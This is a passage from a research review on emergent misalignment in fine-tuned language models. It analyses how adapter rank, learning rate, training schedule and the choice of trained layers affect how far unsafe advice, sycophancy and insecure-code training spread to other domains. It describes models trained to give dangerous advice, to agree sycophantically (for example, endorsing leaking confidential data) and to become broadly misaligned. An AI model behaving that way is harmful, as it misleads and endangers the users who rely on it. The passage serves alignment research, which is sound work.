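The other behavior was sycophancy, or agreeing with users whatever they believe. In one training example, a user thinks he should answer a legal threat by sending a competitor all his company's confidential information, and the model warmly agrees. These models were trained on legal or medical questions and tested on questions from four other domains. Across both behaviors, there are 18 pairs of training and test domains.

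A second language model labeled each answer as showing the behavior, not showing it, or too garbled to count. The team dropped any test in which at least 25% of the answers were garbled. The settings they varied were:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Adapter rank | 1, 2, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, and full fine-tuning |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² |
| Training examples | 2,048 to 6,144 |
| Epochs | 1 to 3 |
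| Batch size | 8 to 64 |
| Weight decay (shrinks the weights slightly at each step) | 0 to 0.1 |

They varied the learning rate in all five models, but varied the number of examples, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay only in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their comparison of slopes across ranks also comes from that model, after training on medical advice.

### A straight line between two rates

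The method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on images like those in training against its accuracy on images from another source. For many pairs of image sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Changing the training settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model to a different point on the same line.

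The axes of these plots use the probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of a rate is the value of z at which Φ(z) equals that rate, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through untransformed rates has to stop or bend at the edges. Probits have no such limits. Mukherjee and colleagues fit

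probit(out-of-domain rate) = α + β·probit(in-domain rate)

where α is the intercept and β is the slope. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite probit, so they replace k answers out of n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) before transforming. Zero unsafe answers out of 256 therefore count as about 0.2%.

Suppose α = −0.5 and β = 0.63. These invented values give the following rates:

| In-domain rate | Its probit | −0.5 + 0.63 × probit | Out-of-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate ÷ in-domain rate |
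|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −0.99 | −1.13 | 13% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.13 | 55% | 0.66 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.79 | 79% | 0.80 |

All four models are on the same line, so they differ only in how strongly they learned the behavior. If a lower rank reduced the in-domain rate from 84% to 50%, the out-of-domain rate would fall from 55% to 31%. The out-of-domain rates alone would make the lower-rank model look narrower, but training the higher-rank model less would have had the same effect. A narrower solution would put the model below the line, for example at 84% in-domain and 35% out-of-domain. The ratio in the last column both rises and falls along the line.

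A toy model shows how such a line could arise. Suppose training strengthens a tendency by t in-domain and by c·t elsewhere, and a prompt triggers the behavior once the tendency passes that prompt's threshold. If the thresholds follow bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

in-domain rate = Φ((t − m₁)/σ₁)

out-of-domain rate = Φ((c·t − m₂)/σ₂)

In this toy model, eliminating t gives a straight line on the probit scale with slope β = c·σ₁/σ₂. Stronger training increases t and moves the model along the line. A narrower solution has a smaller c, so its line is flatter. Methods that differ in breadth produce lines with different slopes that all start at t = 0, which represents the model before fine-tuning.

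### How well the line fits

For each of 14 domain pairs, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the runs from all five models, including both adapter and full fine-tuning runs. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in every pair. For training on medical advice and testing on home repairs, it reached 0.97 under full fine-tuning. Rates were harder to predict for a model left out of the fit, especially for unsafe advice.

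| Measure | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², a separate line for each model | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Median R², predicting a model left out of the fit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median R², predicting a whole model family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Median prediction error for a model left out, percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

For a model left out of the fit, an R² of 0 means that the line's errors are as large as those from always guessing that model's average. R² was negative, meaning the errors were larger, in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice and in none of the 40 on sycophancy. But the typical error in percentage points was almost the same for both behaviors. R² also depends on how much the rates vary, so the lower R² for unsafe advice probably comes partly from out-of-domain rates that varied less.

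OLMo 3 was the clearest exception. When it was trained on sports advice and tested on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Using the line fitted to the other models to predict OLMo 3's cooking answers after sports training gave an R² of −6.81 and a typical error of 14 percentage points. A line that fits several models closely can therefore be quite wrong for another.

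The high R² values are also weaker evidence than they seem that different training methods have the same breadth. The learning rates span six orders of magnitude, and at the lowest ones a model hardly changes, so its in-domain and out-of-domain rates both stay near their starting values. Well-trained models can have high rates both in and out of domain. Any behavior that spreads at all will therefore produce a strong upward trend across such a range. Two methods could differ by ten percentage points out of domain at the same in-domain rate without weakening the trend much, so the slopes for each method are better evidence than the pooled fits.

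The linear relationship holds regardless of the judge. The team rescored answers to medical and home-repair questions with GPT-4o, once with its own instructions and once with the alignment and coherence thresholds from the original emergent misalignment experiments. Across the three scoring methods, slopes under full-model training ranged from about 0.56 to 0.70 and R² from about 0.90 to 0.97. The rates themselves varied far more, with in-domain rates reaching 98% under the team's own judge but only 25% under the original thresholds.

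### The slopes across ranks

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on medical advice, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a separate line for each rank. The slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 across the five test domains. Rank therefore seems to affect mainly how strongly the model learns unsafe advice, and much less how far that advice then spreads. Learning rate, training length and weight decay also mostly moved models along the line, but restricting training to certain layers could change its slope.

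Comparing whole lines also avoids confusing rank with step size. The team set α, the adapter's scaling constant, to twice the rank. If they used the standard scale, Adam's first update could change a matrix's output up to 256 times as much at rank 256 as at rank 1. But each rank was trained at many learning rates, so faster learning only moves a model further along its line.

However, a slope difference of 0.13 can produce a sizable gap in out-of-domain rates. In the invented case, suppose that 1% of in-domain answers are unsafe before training. The line with slope 0.63 then starts at 2.5% out of domain and reaches 55% when the in-domain rate is 84%, while a line with slope 0.50 from the same starting point reaches only 38%. If the two lines crossed at an in-domain rate of 50% instead, the gap at 84% would be about five percentage points. Rank could therefore have a moderate effect within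 the reported limit, though 0.13 is the largest difference over five domains and part of it may be noise.

Comparing different ranks at equal in-domain rates would show how large the effect is. The team made this kind of comparison for the choice of layers, pairing runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points and comparing their out-of-domain rates. They did not do the same for rank, although their rank sweep may already contain enough runs to do it.

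The evidence on rank also covers only one model and one training domain. Sycophancy would be a poor second test because a lower rank could hardly make it spread further. Its in-domain and out-of-domain rates were usually about equal, whichever part of the model the team trained.

Even so, this is the most informative test so far of the general claim that low capacity favors broad solutions. If the claim held for bad medical advice, low-rank adapters should have had clearly steeper lines than full fine-tuning. The slopes are more consistent with Drake and Eberstadt's distance-and-capacity account. They fit its untested prediction that bad medical advice spreads with low-rank adapters too, although they come from a 14B model and Drake and Eberstadt used a 32B one.

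### The apparent conflict with insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Between rank 1 and rank 64, the rate of insecure code rose from 1.4% to 5.4%, while broad misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. If both models were on one line with the hypothetical slope of 0.63, the rank-64 model would have shown about 19% broad misalignment.

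The slope differences that Mukherjee and colleagues allow for are also too small to explain the effect. On the probit scale, broad misalignment fell by 0.97 between the two ranks. In the hypothetical case, changing the slope from 0.63 to 0.50 lowered the out-of-domain probit by 0.43, less than half as much.

But the evidence for the in-domain half of the pattern is very weak. If the insecure-code rate is a share of all answers, it could rise just because higher-rank models gave more of their answers as code. At rank 1, about 20% of answers were code, so a rate of 1.4% would mean that about 7% of the code was insecure. If the 12% prose share that Drake and Eberstadt report is for rank 64, then 88% of answers at that rank were code, and a rate of 5.4% would mean that about 6% of the code was insecure. On these assumptions, the higher-rank model wrote code more often, but the share of its code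 that was insecure was no higher.

Cundy has a less noisy measure of in-domain learning, the loss on held-out insecure code. This loss fell along with misalignment above a rank of around 50, which is consistent with the solutions becoming narrower. However, the loss averages over every token, and only a few tokens determine whether a program has a vulnerability. A high-rank adapter could lower the loss by matching the style of the training code without making the model more likely to write vulnerable programs.

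The difference between rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning is harder to dismiss because it held across four seeds. In the instruct model, the gap between 3.4% and 0.3% is 0.88 on the probit scale, so both methods could fall on one line only if they differed greatly in how well they taught insecure coding. That remains possible, because the evidence that full fine-tuning taught insecure coding at all is weak.

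### Why both results may hold

Mukherjee and colleagues trained on overt data, while Drake and Eberstadt varied rank on covert data. The distance-and-capacity account assumes that insecure code is farther from broad misalignment than bad medical advice is. If that is right, rank should matter only for the code.

The two studies also tested different but overlapping ranges of model size. Their results show no conflict on the 14B Qwen2.5 model, where rank had little visible effect with either kind of data, although misalignment rates on insecure code were low enough to hide an effect. The disagreement comes from the 32B model, which Mukherjee's group did not train.

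Model size alone is probably not the explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct mostly rose as its training loss on risky financial advice fell, and that different learning schedules did not lead to meaningfully different solutions. So at 32B too, with overt data, the strength of learning seems to account for most of the variation. However, this comparison varied the schedule rather than the rank, and it used training loss rather than the in-domain rate of the trained behavior.

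The studies also define "out of domain" differently, which may matter as much as the difference in data. Mukherjee and colleagues asked for advice in new domains and counted any unsafe advice. Drake and Eberstadt used the eight open-ended questions with the stricter original thresholds. When Mukherjee's group scored about 547,000 medical and home-repair answers both ways, their own judge classed 25.4% as unsafe, but only 4.3% were misaligned by the original thresholds. A model can give dangerous advice, such as rewiring a socket with the power on, without saying it wants to rule over humans. Rank might have little effect on how far bad advice spreads to other advice, but more effect on whether it turns into hostility.

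Research on image classifiers also gives reasons not to expect a single line everywhere. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumors in tissue from some hospitals and tested them on tissue from another. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue from the new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy stays curved even on the probit scale when the data contain spurious correlations, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer.

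An inverse relation is also possible, as in the insecure-code results. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that better in-domain performance can accompany worse out-of-domain performance when models memorize noisy data with many irrelevant features. Nobody has shown that high-rank adapters memorize insecure code similarly, but the relation could still differ for code because the line was fitted to results from bad-advice training.

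### An experiment that would decide

To test whether rank affects breadth, researchers could train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and, separately, on bad medical advice, using adapters of ranks from 1 to 256 and full fine-tuning. Each combination would need several seeds and several learning rates, so that models of every rank reach similar rates of the trained behavior in-domain.

The in-domain test for code should use new requests that require a program as the answer, and measure the share of programs with a vulnerability. Models trained on secure code would show how often vulnerabilities occur without the harmful data. For the out-of-domain test, every model should answer both the eight open-ended questions and requests for advice in domains it wasn't trained on, in a format that produces prose. Otherwise, a difference in results between the datasets could again come from a difference between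 the tests.

The explanations predict different results when researchers compare models with equal in-domain rates:

| Explanation | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rank changes only the strength of learning | Same out-of-domain rate at every rank | Same out-of-domain rate at every rank |
| Low capacity favors broad solutions only for distant tasks | Higher out-of-domain rate at low rank | Same out-of-domain rate at every rank |
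| Low capacity favors broad solutions in general | Higher out-of-domain rate at low rank | Higher out-of-domain rate at low rank |

Suppose rank-1 and rank-256 adapters both lead the model to write vulnerable programs in 30% of tests. If broad misalignment is still 10% at rank 1 and 1% at rank 256, rank changes breadth for insecure code. If broad misalignment is about the same at both ranks, the fall that Drake and Eberstadt saw probably came from differences in what their adapters had learned in-domain, or from chance variation between single runs.

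## Learning rate, schedule and length of training

A higher learning rate can teach a model more in the same number of steps, lead training to a different solution with the same loss, or damage the model so that its answers stop making sense. Tuning the learning rate until two methods reach the same in-domain rate assumes that only the first effect occurs.

When steps are small, progress depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Three epochs at 10⁻⁵ should therefore end near the same place as one epoch at 3×10⁻⁵. A longer run at a lower rate can replace a shorter run at a higher rate if the higher rate only speeds up learning.

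Large steps can also change which solution training finds, because they can't settle where the loss curves sharply. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Each step of plain gradient descent gives

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w

With λ = 100, a learning rate of 0.005 halves the distance to the minimum at each step, but a rate of 0.03 doubles it and reverses its sign. Training at the higher rate would leave this minimum and could stop only at a flatter one. If narrow solutions are sharper than broad ones, a high learning rate would therefore favor broad solutions, even when both have the same loss. Adam has a different stability limit, but a high learning rate still rules out sharp minima. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* lists sharpness as something to measure in future work.

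Damage to coherence can raise or lower the measured misalignment. The original scoring method discards incoherent answers, so a damaged model may appear less misaligned if its most misaligned answers are also incoherent. An average alignment score without a coherence filter can count incoherent answers as misaligned.

Telling these effects apart requires runs that have learned the trained behavior equally well at different learning rates. None of the main experiments makes that comparison directly:

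| Experiment | Training | What varied | Measure of in-domain learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Adapters and full fine-tuning, mostly on bad advice | Learning rate, epochs | In-domain rate of every run, but no pairs matched across learning rates |
| *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* | Adapters on risky financial advice | Schedule | Training loss |
| Drake and Eberstadt, grid | Full fine-tuning on insecure code | Learning rate, epochs | None reported |
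| Drake and Eberstadt, checkpoints | Full fine-tuning on insecure code | Number of steps | Security of the code the model writes |

### Training loss and misalignment

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained adapters on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its code-specialized version and Microsoft's Phi-4. The training data included insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. The paper compared each model's final training loss with its average harmlessness score, from 0 to 100, on the eight standard questions, each asked in three formats.

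In most cases, misalignment rose linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell. If halving the loss from 2 to 1 lowered a model's harmlessness by 10 points, halving it again to 0.5 would lower it by about another 10. There were exceptions, such as Phi-4, whose loss on financial advice fell quickly and then hardly changed.

The harmlessness score helps to separate misalignment from damage, because the researchers told the judge not to count gibberish or unhelpful answers as harmful. They also collected ordinary alignment scores, which do depend on coherence. In their experiments on schedules, harmlessness averaged 67.6 and alignment 34.2 on 200 general user questions, so many answers seem to have been poor without being harmful. But both scores had the same correlation with training loss on these questions (0.51), which suggests that lost coherence probably doesn't fully explain the relation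 between loss and misalignment.

Part of the relation between loss and alignment may not depend on harmful data. One experiment used two training sets built from the same chemistry questions on an online forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both produced some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Without a control model trained on harmless data to the same loss, researchers can't tell how much of a fall in alignment comes from what the examples teach and how much from fine-tuning in general.

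Training loss is also an imperfect substitute for the in-domain rate, because a model can lower the loss by copying the style of the training answers or memorizing them. Two models with equal loss may therefore differ in how well they have learned the behavior.

### Schedules and the Max Score Difference

A schedule changes the learning rate during training. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, to see whether any produced a better-aligned model that fit the data equally well. Each run took about 300 steps, with a learning rate of either 10⁻⁵ or 3×10⁻⁵. Cosine schedules lower the rate along half a cosine wave, and some runs restarted the wave partway through. Cyclic schedules repeatedly raise and lower the rate, with peaks that stay the same height or shrink. A sudden rise in the learning rate might push the model out of one minimum and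 into another.

To look for such a case, the team defined the Max Score Difference. Take every pair of runs in which run A has a lower training loss than run B but a higher alignment score. The measure is the largest value of

score(A) − score(B)

Suppose three runs have losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and scores of 60, 55 and 58. The third run has a lower loss than the second and scores three points higher, so the Max Score Difference is 3. The first run has the highest score, but it doesn't count as a better solution because its loss is also the highest.

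The measure depends heavily on the number of test questions. These are the values for the harmlessness score:

| Test questions | 24 questions | 50 | 100 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 18.8 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| Questions designed to test harmfulness | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.1 (320 questions) |
| Standard questions in three formats | 17.0 | | | |

A maximum over many pairs favors comparisons inflated by chance, so it will be positive even if every schedule is equally good. If chance differences between questions were the only cause, the maximum should be roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The 15.7 points at 24 questions would then fall to about 4.3 at 320, and the 18.8 points to about 6.5 at 200. The measured values are even lower, so there is no sign of a schedule that produces clearly better alignment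 at a lower loss.

Random variation in the sampled answers can't explain the large gaps on 24 questions. The models answered each standard question 100 times, which makes 2,400 answers per run. Scores between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 50, so the standard error is at most about one point for a run's average and 1.4 points for the difference between two runs, far less than a gap of 17 points. The runs probably did differ on those particular questions, but in ways that canceled out over a broader set. The experiments on rank used only the eight standard questions, so even a reliable difference in their results may be weak evidence about behavior in general.

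Across the schedules, the correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.83 on the standard questions, 0.75 on the 320 harmfulness questions and 0.51 on the 200 general ones. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on loss accounts for about 69%, 56% and 26% of the variation in harmlessness. Loss therefore predicts misalignment well on questions that tend to elicit it, but less well on everyday requests.

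The experiment is also a limited test of whether better solutions exist. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had almost identical loss curves, and the cosine curves were close together by the end. If the schedules barely changed the path of training, the runs had little chance of reaching different minima. It is unclear whether they reached the same minimum or several that all cause misalignment. The experiment also covered only adapters and one overt dataset, risky financial advice. On the distance-and-capacity account, training on that dataset should cause broad misalignment with any method, so insecure code would be a more informative choice.

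### Learning rate and epochs at a given strength

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that learning rate and training length, like rank, mostly move models along one fitted line. But they fitted separate lines for different ranks and weight decays, and did not do this for learning rates or numbers of epochs.

A single line fitted to spread against in-domain rate can hide an effect of the learning rate. At a fixed number of steps, runs with higher learning rates usually have higher in-domain rates. If a higher learning rate also made the behavior spread more at a given in-domain rate, the points would still rise smoothly, just more steeply. Even when the line fits well, separating the two effects requires runs that reach the same in-domain rate with different learning rates.

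The sweeps on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct may already contain such runs. The baseline used 2,048 examples in batches of 16, or 128 steps per epoch, and other runs lasted two or three epochs. A three-epoch run at a low learning rate could have the same in-domain rate as a one-epoch run at a higher one. To compare which layers to train, the team matched runs by in-domain rate and held the number of epochs fixed, but the learning rate could differ. Matching runs that trained the same layers at different learning rates would test the effect of the learning rate itself.

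Their closest thing to a separate test of training length is the comparison of training-set sizes. With one epoch, 6,144 examples take three times as many steps as 2,048. Runs with different amounts of data fell close to one line in all five test domains, with R² of at least 0.9. This suggests that longer training has no large effect on breadth, though a moderate effect is still possible with a high R². The baseline settings also list only one random seed.

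Severe damage from high learning rates doesn't appear in these results, because the team dropped tests with too many garbled answers.

For insecure code, the main evidence is Drake and Eberstadt's grid of full fine-tuning runs, which produced at most 1.6% misalignment among coherent prose answers. The runs used three learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵, and lasted one to three epochs, so the product of learning rate and epochs varied 15-fold.

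If full fine-tuning spread insecure coding as broadly as adapters do, a full fine-tuning run that learned to write insecure code as well as the adapters did should have shown similar misalignment. But Drake and Eberstadt don't report in-domain rates for the grid, so readers can't check whether any run learned it that well. They also trained only one model per combination of settings.

The 1.6% figure comes from a run at the lowest learning rate, which produced the most prose answers. Models trained at higher learning rates answered more often in code, so their results rest on fewer prose answers. The figure represents about seven misaligned answers out of 429, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 3.3%. By the same measure, the rank-32 adapter on the ladder gave 6.6%, well above this interval, but the rank-64 adapter gave 3.1%, which is within it. The grid is therefore better evidence of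 a difference between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters than of one between full fine-tuning and rank 64.

The grid doesn't cover adapters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained adapters on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at both 10⁻⁵ and 3×10⁻⁵, but its tables don't compare the results. That comparison would help show whether the adapters' misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment depends on the learning rate.

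### Whether broad behavior appears before or after the narrow skill

If a model learned the narrow behavior first and the broad behavior later, stopping training early could keep the first without the second. But a delay between the two doesn't by itself show that the model learns them separately.

In the invented example from the previous section, the out-of-domain probit is −0.5 + 0.63 times the in-domain probit. If one underlying tendency grows steadily and moves a model along this line, the out-of-domain rate reaches 10% when the in-domain rate is about 11%, so at first the two behaviors seem to appear together. The out-of-domain rate doesn't reach 50% until the in-domain rate is 79%, so the broad behavior seems to come later when the threshold is 50%. A stricter test for the broad behavior would make the delay look longer. No checkpoint in this example has a lower out-of-domain rate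 than the line gives for its in-domain rate, so stopping early only produces a model that has learned less.

Some evidence suggests that misalignment can appear abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that compares learning with chemical systems, reports that Turner and colleagues found that rank-one adapters learn directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. It also reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found a behavioral transition well after the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) peaked, and that they treat the peak as an early warning of the transition.

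Such a delay is plausible because answers may change only after many small weight changes have added up. But the gradient norm measures how steep the loss is, not how often the model gives the trained answers, so the delay doesn't establish that the narrow behavior came first. An abrupt change is also compatible with the smooth relation between loss and misalignment, because that relation compares the final models from separate runs. Within a single run, loss and alignment could both fall quickly in the same few steps.

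Drake and Eberstadt saved checkpoints to look for a hidden misaligned phase, and these also provide evidence about timing. The table compares their full fine-tuning runs on insecure and secure code. A lower security score means the model's code was less secure.

| Step | Security score, insecure data | Security score, secure data | Misaligned, insecure data | Misaligned, secure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
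| 11 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 0.75% | 0.88% |
| 20 | 43.4 | 50.9 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 37 | 40.3 | 45.7 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| 67 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| 123 | 37.3 | 41.4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 224 | 34.3 | 43.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 410 | 28.4 | 41.9 | 0.12% | 0.38% |
| Final | 32.0 | 37.2 | 0.12% | 0.00% |

At step 11, the model trained on insecure code still wrote slightly more secure code than the control, but by step 20 the order had reversed. The checkpoints' step numbers grow by a constant factor, which would put the final checkpoint at about step 750 and mean that each step used eight examples. If so, a difference between the datasets appeared after about 160 of the 6,000 examples.

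The narrow skill therefore seems to begin early, but the gap between the two runs doesn't grow steadily afterwards, and only that gap can reflect the harmful data. This model never became broadly misaligned, so the run can't show whether the narrow skill or broad misalignment comes first when both appear, and early stopping had no broad misalignment to prevent.

Bad medical advice would be a better test because it produces both behaviors under full fine-tuning. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout training, measure the in-domain and out-of-domain rates at each one, and compare them with the line fitted to finished models. Early stopping would give a narrower model only if some checkpoints fell below that line, meaning they misbehaved less out of domain than finished models with the same in-domain rate.

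## Which layers and modules are trained

Changing the rank, learning rate or training length mostly shifts the in-domain and out-of-domain rates of the trained behavior along a single line, but the choice of layers can change the slope of that line. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, at a given in-domain rate, unsafe behavior spread less when they trained only the layers nearest the output.

### Training three layers at a time

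The team split each of their five models into chunks of three consecutive layers, then trained one chunk at a time with the rest of the model frozen. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first chunk is the three layers nearest the input and the last is the three nearest the output. They used the same bad-advice data and test domains as in their other experiments, and fitted a line for each chunk.

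The two training sets, each with five test domains, make 10 pairs. Training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first layers in all 10 pairs when all models were pooled, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. The change was fairly gradual, and the slope tended to fall as the trained chunk moved toward the output in 49 of the 50 combinations of model and domain pair.

For OLMo-3-7B, trained on medical advice and tested on sports questions, training only the first three layers made the behavior spread more (a slope of 1.15) than training the whole model (0.82) or only the last three layers (0.69). But for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on medical advice and tested on cybersecurity, the slope was about 0.77 for both the first layers and the whole model, and 0.60 for the last layers.

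These differences are larger than those between ranks. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope for the last three layers was lower than the whole-model slope in all 10 domain pairs, by a median of 0.28. All 10 gaps exceeded 0.13, the largest difference between adapters and full fine-tuning in the same model.

This result is hard to explain by capacity alone. The first and last three-layer chunks of a 48-layer model have the same number of trainable parameters, one-sixteenth of the model's layer weights. Yet training only one of them can make the behavior spread more than whole-model training does, while training only the other makes it spread less. If low capacity favors broad solutions, then either the number of trainable weights is a poor measure of capacity or their location matters more.

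The pattern holds regardless of the choice of judge. For models trained on medical data and tested on home-repair questions, slopes across the team's three scoring methods ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 for the first layers and from 0.37 to 0.55 for the last. All of these experiments used overt data, so they don't show whether depth has the same effect when models are trained on insecure code.

### The effect at equal in-domain rates

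The last layers may learn less, which would reduce spread even if breadth stayed the same. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained one block of eight layers at a time in Llama 3 8B and tested the model on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy was 60.7% for the first eight layers and 31.6% for the last eight. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) got its best results from the middle of the network. On the same kind of problems, adapters in the upper-middle fifth of OLMo2-7B scored 37.5%, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. The two papers' results conflict on early layers, but in both, the last layers learned poorly when trained alone.

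Mukherjee and colleagues dealt with this by pairing first-layer and last-layer runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. Both runs in a pair also used the same base model, training domain, amount of data, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay, and either the same adapter rank or full fine-tuning. This produced 302 pairs and 1,450 comparisons of out-of-domain rates.

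| Comparisons | Number | Median difference, last minus first layers | Last layers spread less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,450 | −1.95 points | 63.2% |
| Both in-domain rates at least 50% | 376 | −28.23 points | 94.4% |

The figures imply that training the last layers spreads the behavior less in only about 52% of the remaining 1,074 comparisons. Training the last layers therefore makes a large difference only once a model has learned the behavior well.

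Two lines with different slopes would produce this pattern if they start from the same untrained model. For medical training and home-repair questions, the slopes were 0.63 for the first layers and 0.37 for the last. Suppose that 1% of answers are unsafe in both domains before training. The starting rate is invented, but the lines then give:

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, first layers | Out-of-domain rate, last layers |
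|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% | 7% |
| 84% | 41% | 14% |

The gap is about one point at the top of the table and 27 points at the bottom. Even with the lower slope, the behavior spreads, so training only the last layers doesn't give a fully narrow solution.

The 1,450 comparisons are not independent, because each pair of runs counts once for every test domain. About three-quarters of them come from Qwen2.5-14B. The median difference was negative in all five models, ranging from −1.2 points in Falcon Mamba to −7.1 in Qwen2.5-7B. Matched runs could have different learning rates, so part of the difference could come from learning rate rather than depth.

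### Sycophancy and reading comprehension

The depth of the trained layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which was about as common outside the training domain as inside it at every depth. The team suggests that sycophancy generalizes so easily that the other domains are effectively part of the training domain.

The prompt format may be one reason the sycophancy spreads. In both of the paper's examples of sycophancy training, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. A model could learn from such prompts to agree with any stated belief, almost regardless of topic, and would then also agree in the test questions if they follow the same pattern. Rewording the test questions so that the user only implies the belief would show how much of the spread depends on this format.

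Depth did have an effect on a harmless task. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. They scored answers by word overlap with reference answers, not with a language model judge. Earlier chunks again had steeper slopes. Depth can therefore affect how well a skill learned from harmless data carries over to new material, so an explanation that applies only to harmful behavior would be incomplete.

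### Steering at different layers

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would show the same dependence on depth, as it might if some layers hold the features that make unsafe behavior broad. They computed a misalignment direction for each layer from a model trained on bad medical advice, then added it to the original model's activations at every token, one layer at a time and at several strengths.

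Steering at a middle layer produced far more unsafe answers than steering at early or late layers. The team report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) also found steering most effective at a middle layer. With steering, the slope between in-domain and out-of-domain rates showed no consistent trend with depth, but it fell almost steadily with depth when the team trained chunks of the same model.

The absence of a trend is weak evidence. Where steering barely changed the unsafe rates, there was little variation to fit, and the slopes were noisy. Training can also make a late layer respond differently to medical questions than to other questions, which might allow a narrow solution there. Steering with a fixed vector at that layer could not reproduce this difference.

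The mismatch does show that the layer where steering works best is a poor guide to which layers to train. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) found something similar in a six-layer, 31-million-parameter model they had trained on artificial facts. Editing a fact often worked better when they trained only some of the layers, but the best layers depended on the training method and the size of the edit. Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs to find where information matters, was of limited use for choosing those layers.

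### Why later layers might spread a behavior less

Mukherjee and colleagues leave the cause open, and nobody has directly tested the explanations below.

One possible explanation is the amount of computation left after the change. In Qwen2.5-14B, 45 layers follow the first chunk, so a small change there in how the model processes a request can affect everything it computes afterward. No layers follow the last chunk, so an update there can only change how the model uses features it has already computed.

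But having few layers left doesn't by itself make a change narrow. The last layers help produce every answer, so an update there could make reckless wording more likely in every domain. Sycophancy spread just as well from the last layers as from the first, which is also evidence against this explanation unless sycophancy is a special case. The steering results don't support it either, but their slopes are too noisy to rule it out.

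The wording of the answers could explain the difference between the two behaviors. Bad medical advice might tell someone not to see a doctor, and bad home-repair advice might tell someone to leave the power on. Both kinds of advice disregard safety, but they share few phrases. If late training mostly makes particular phrases more likely, it would teach the bad medical advice without much effect on home-repair advice. Sycophantic answers can use the same words of agreement about any topic, so learning those words would be enough for the behavior to spread.

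*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. It examined which internal features changed when four models became misaligned. Changes in safety-related features, such as weaker refusals, were clearest in the middle layers. Features for general prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features for output structure dominated the later ones. The SQuAD result fits less well, because short answers taken from a passage have much the same form whatever the passage is about. A direct test would be to rewrite the sycophantic training answers without stock phrases of agreement. If wording is the cause, training the last layers should then spread sycophancy less than training the first layers.

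Safety behavior may depend especially on early layers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and reports that safety training disproportionately affected earlier layers. Chopra bases this partly on finding three unusual directions of change at layer 7 and one at layer 22 after safety training. But another of Chopra's measures shows more change at the later layer. The similarity between the model's internal features before and after safety training fell to 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22.

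The size of the weight changes doesn't explain the spread well either. Zhao and colleagues found that during ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo2-13B, the change in the attention matrices roughly doubled from the early layers to the last. If larger changes caused more spread, the last layers would be its most likely source. But in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, training the earlier layers as well raised the slope, which suggests that modest changes in those layers can have broad effects.

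### Early layers and subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning also suggests that early layers matter. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data generated by another model, even though the data don't mention the trait. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls may start to name owls as its favorite animal.

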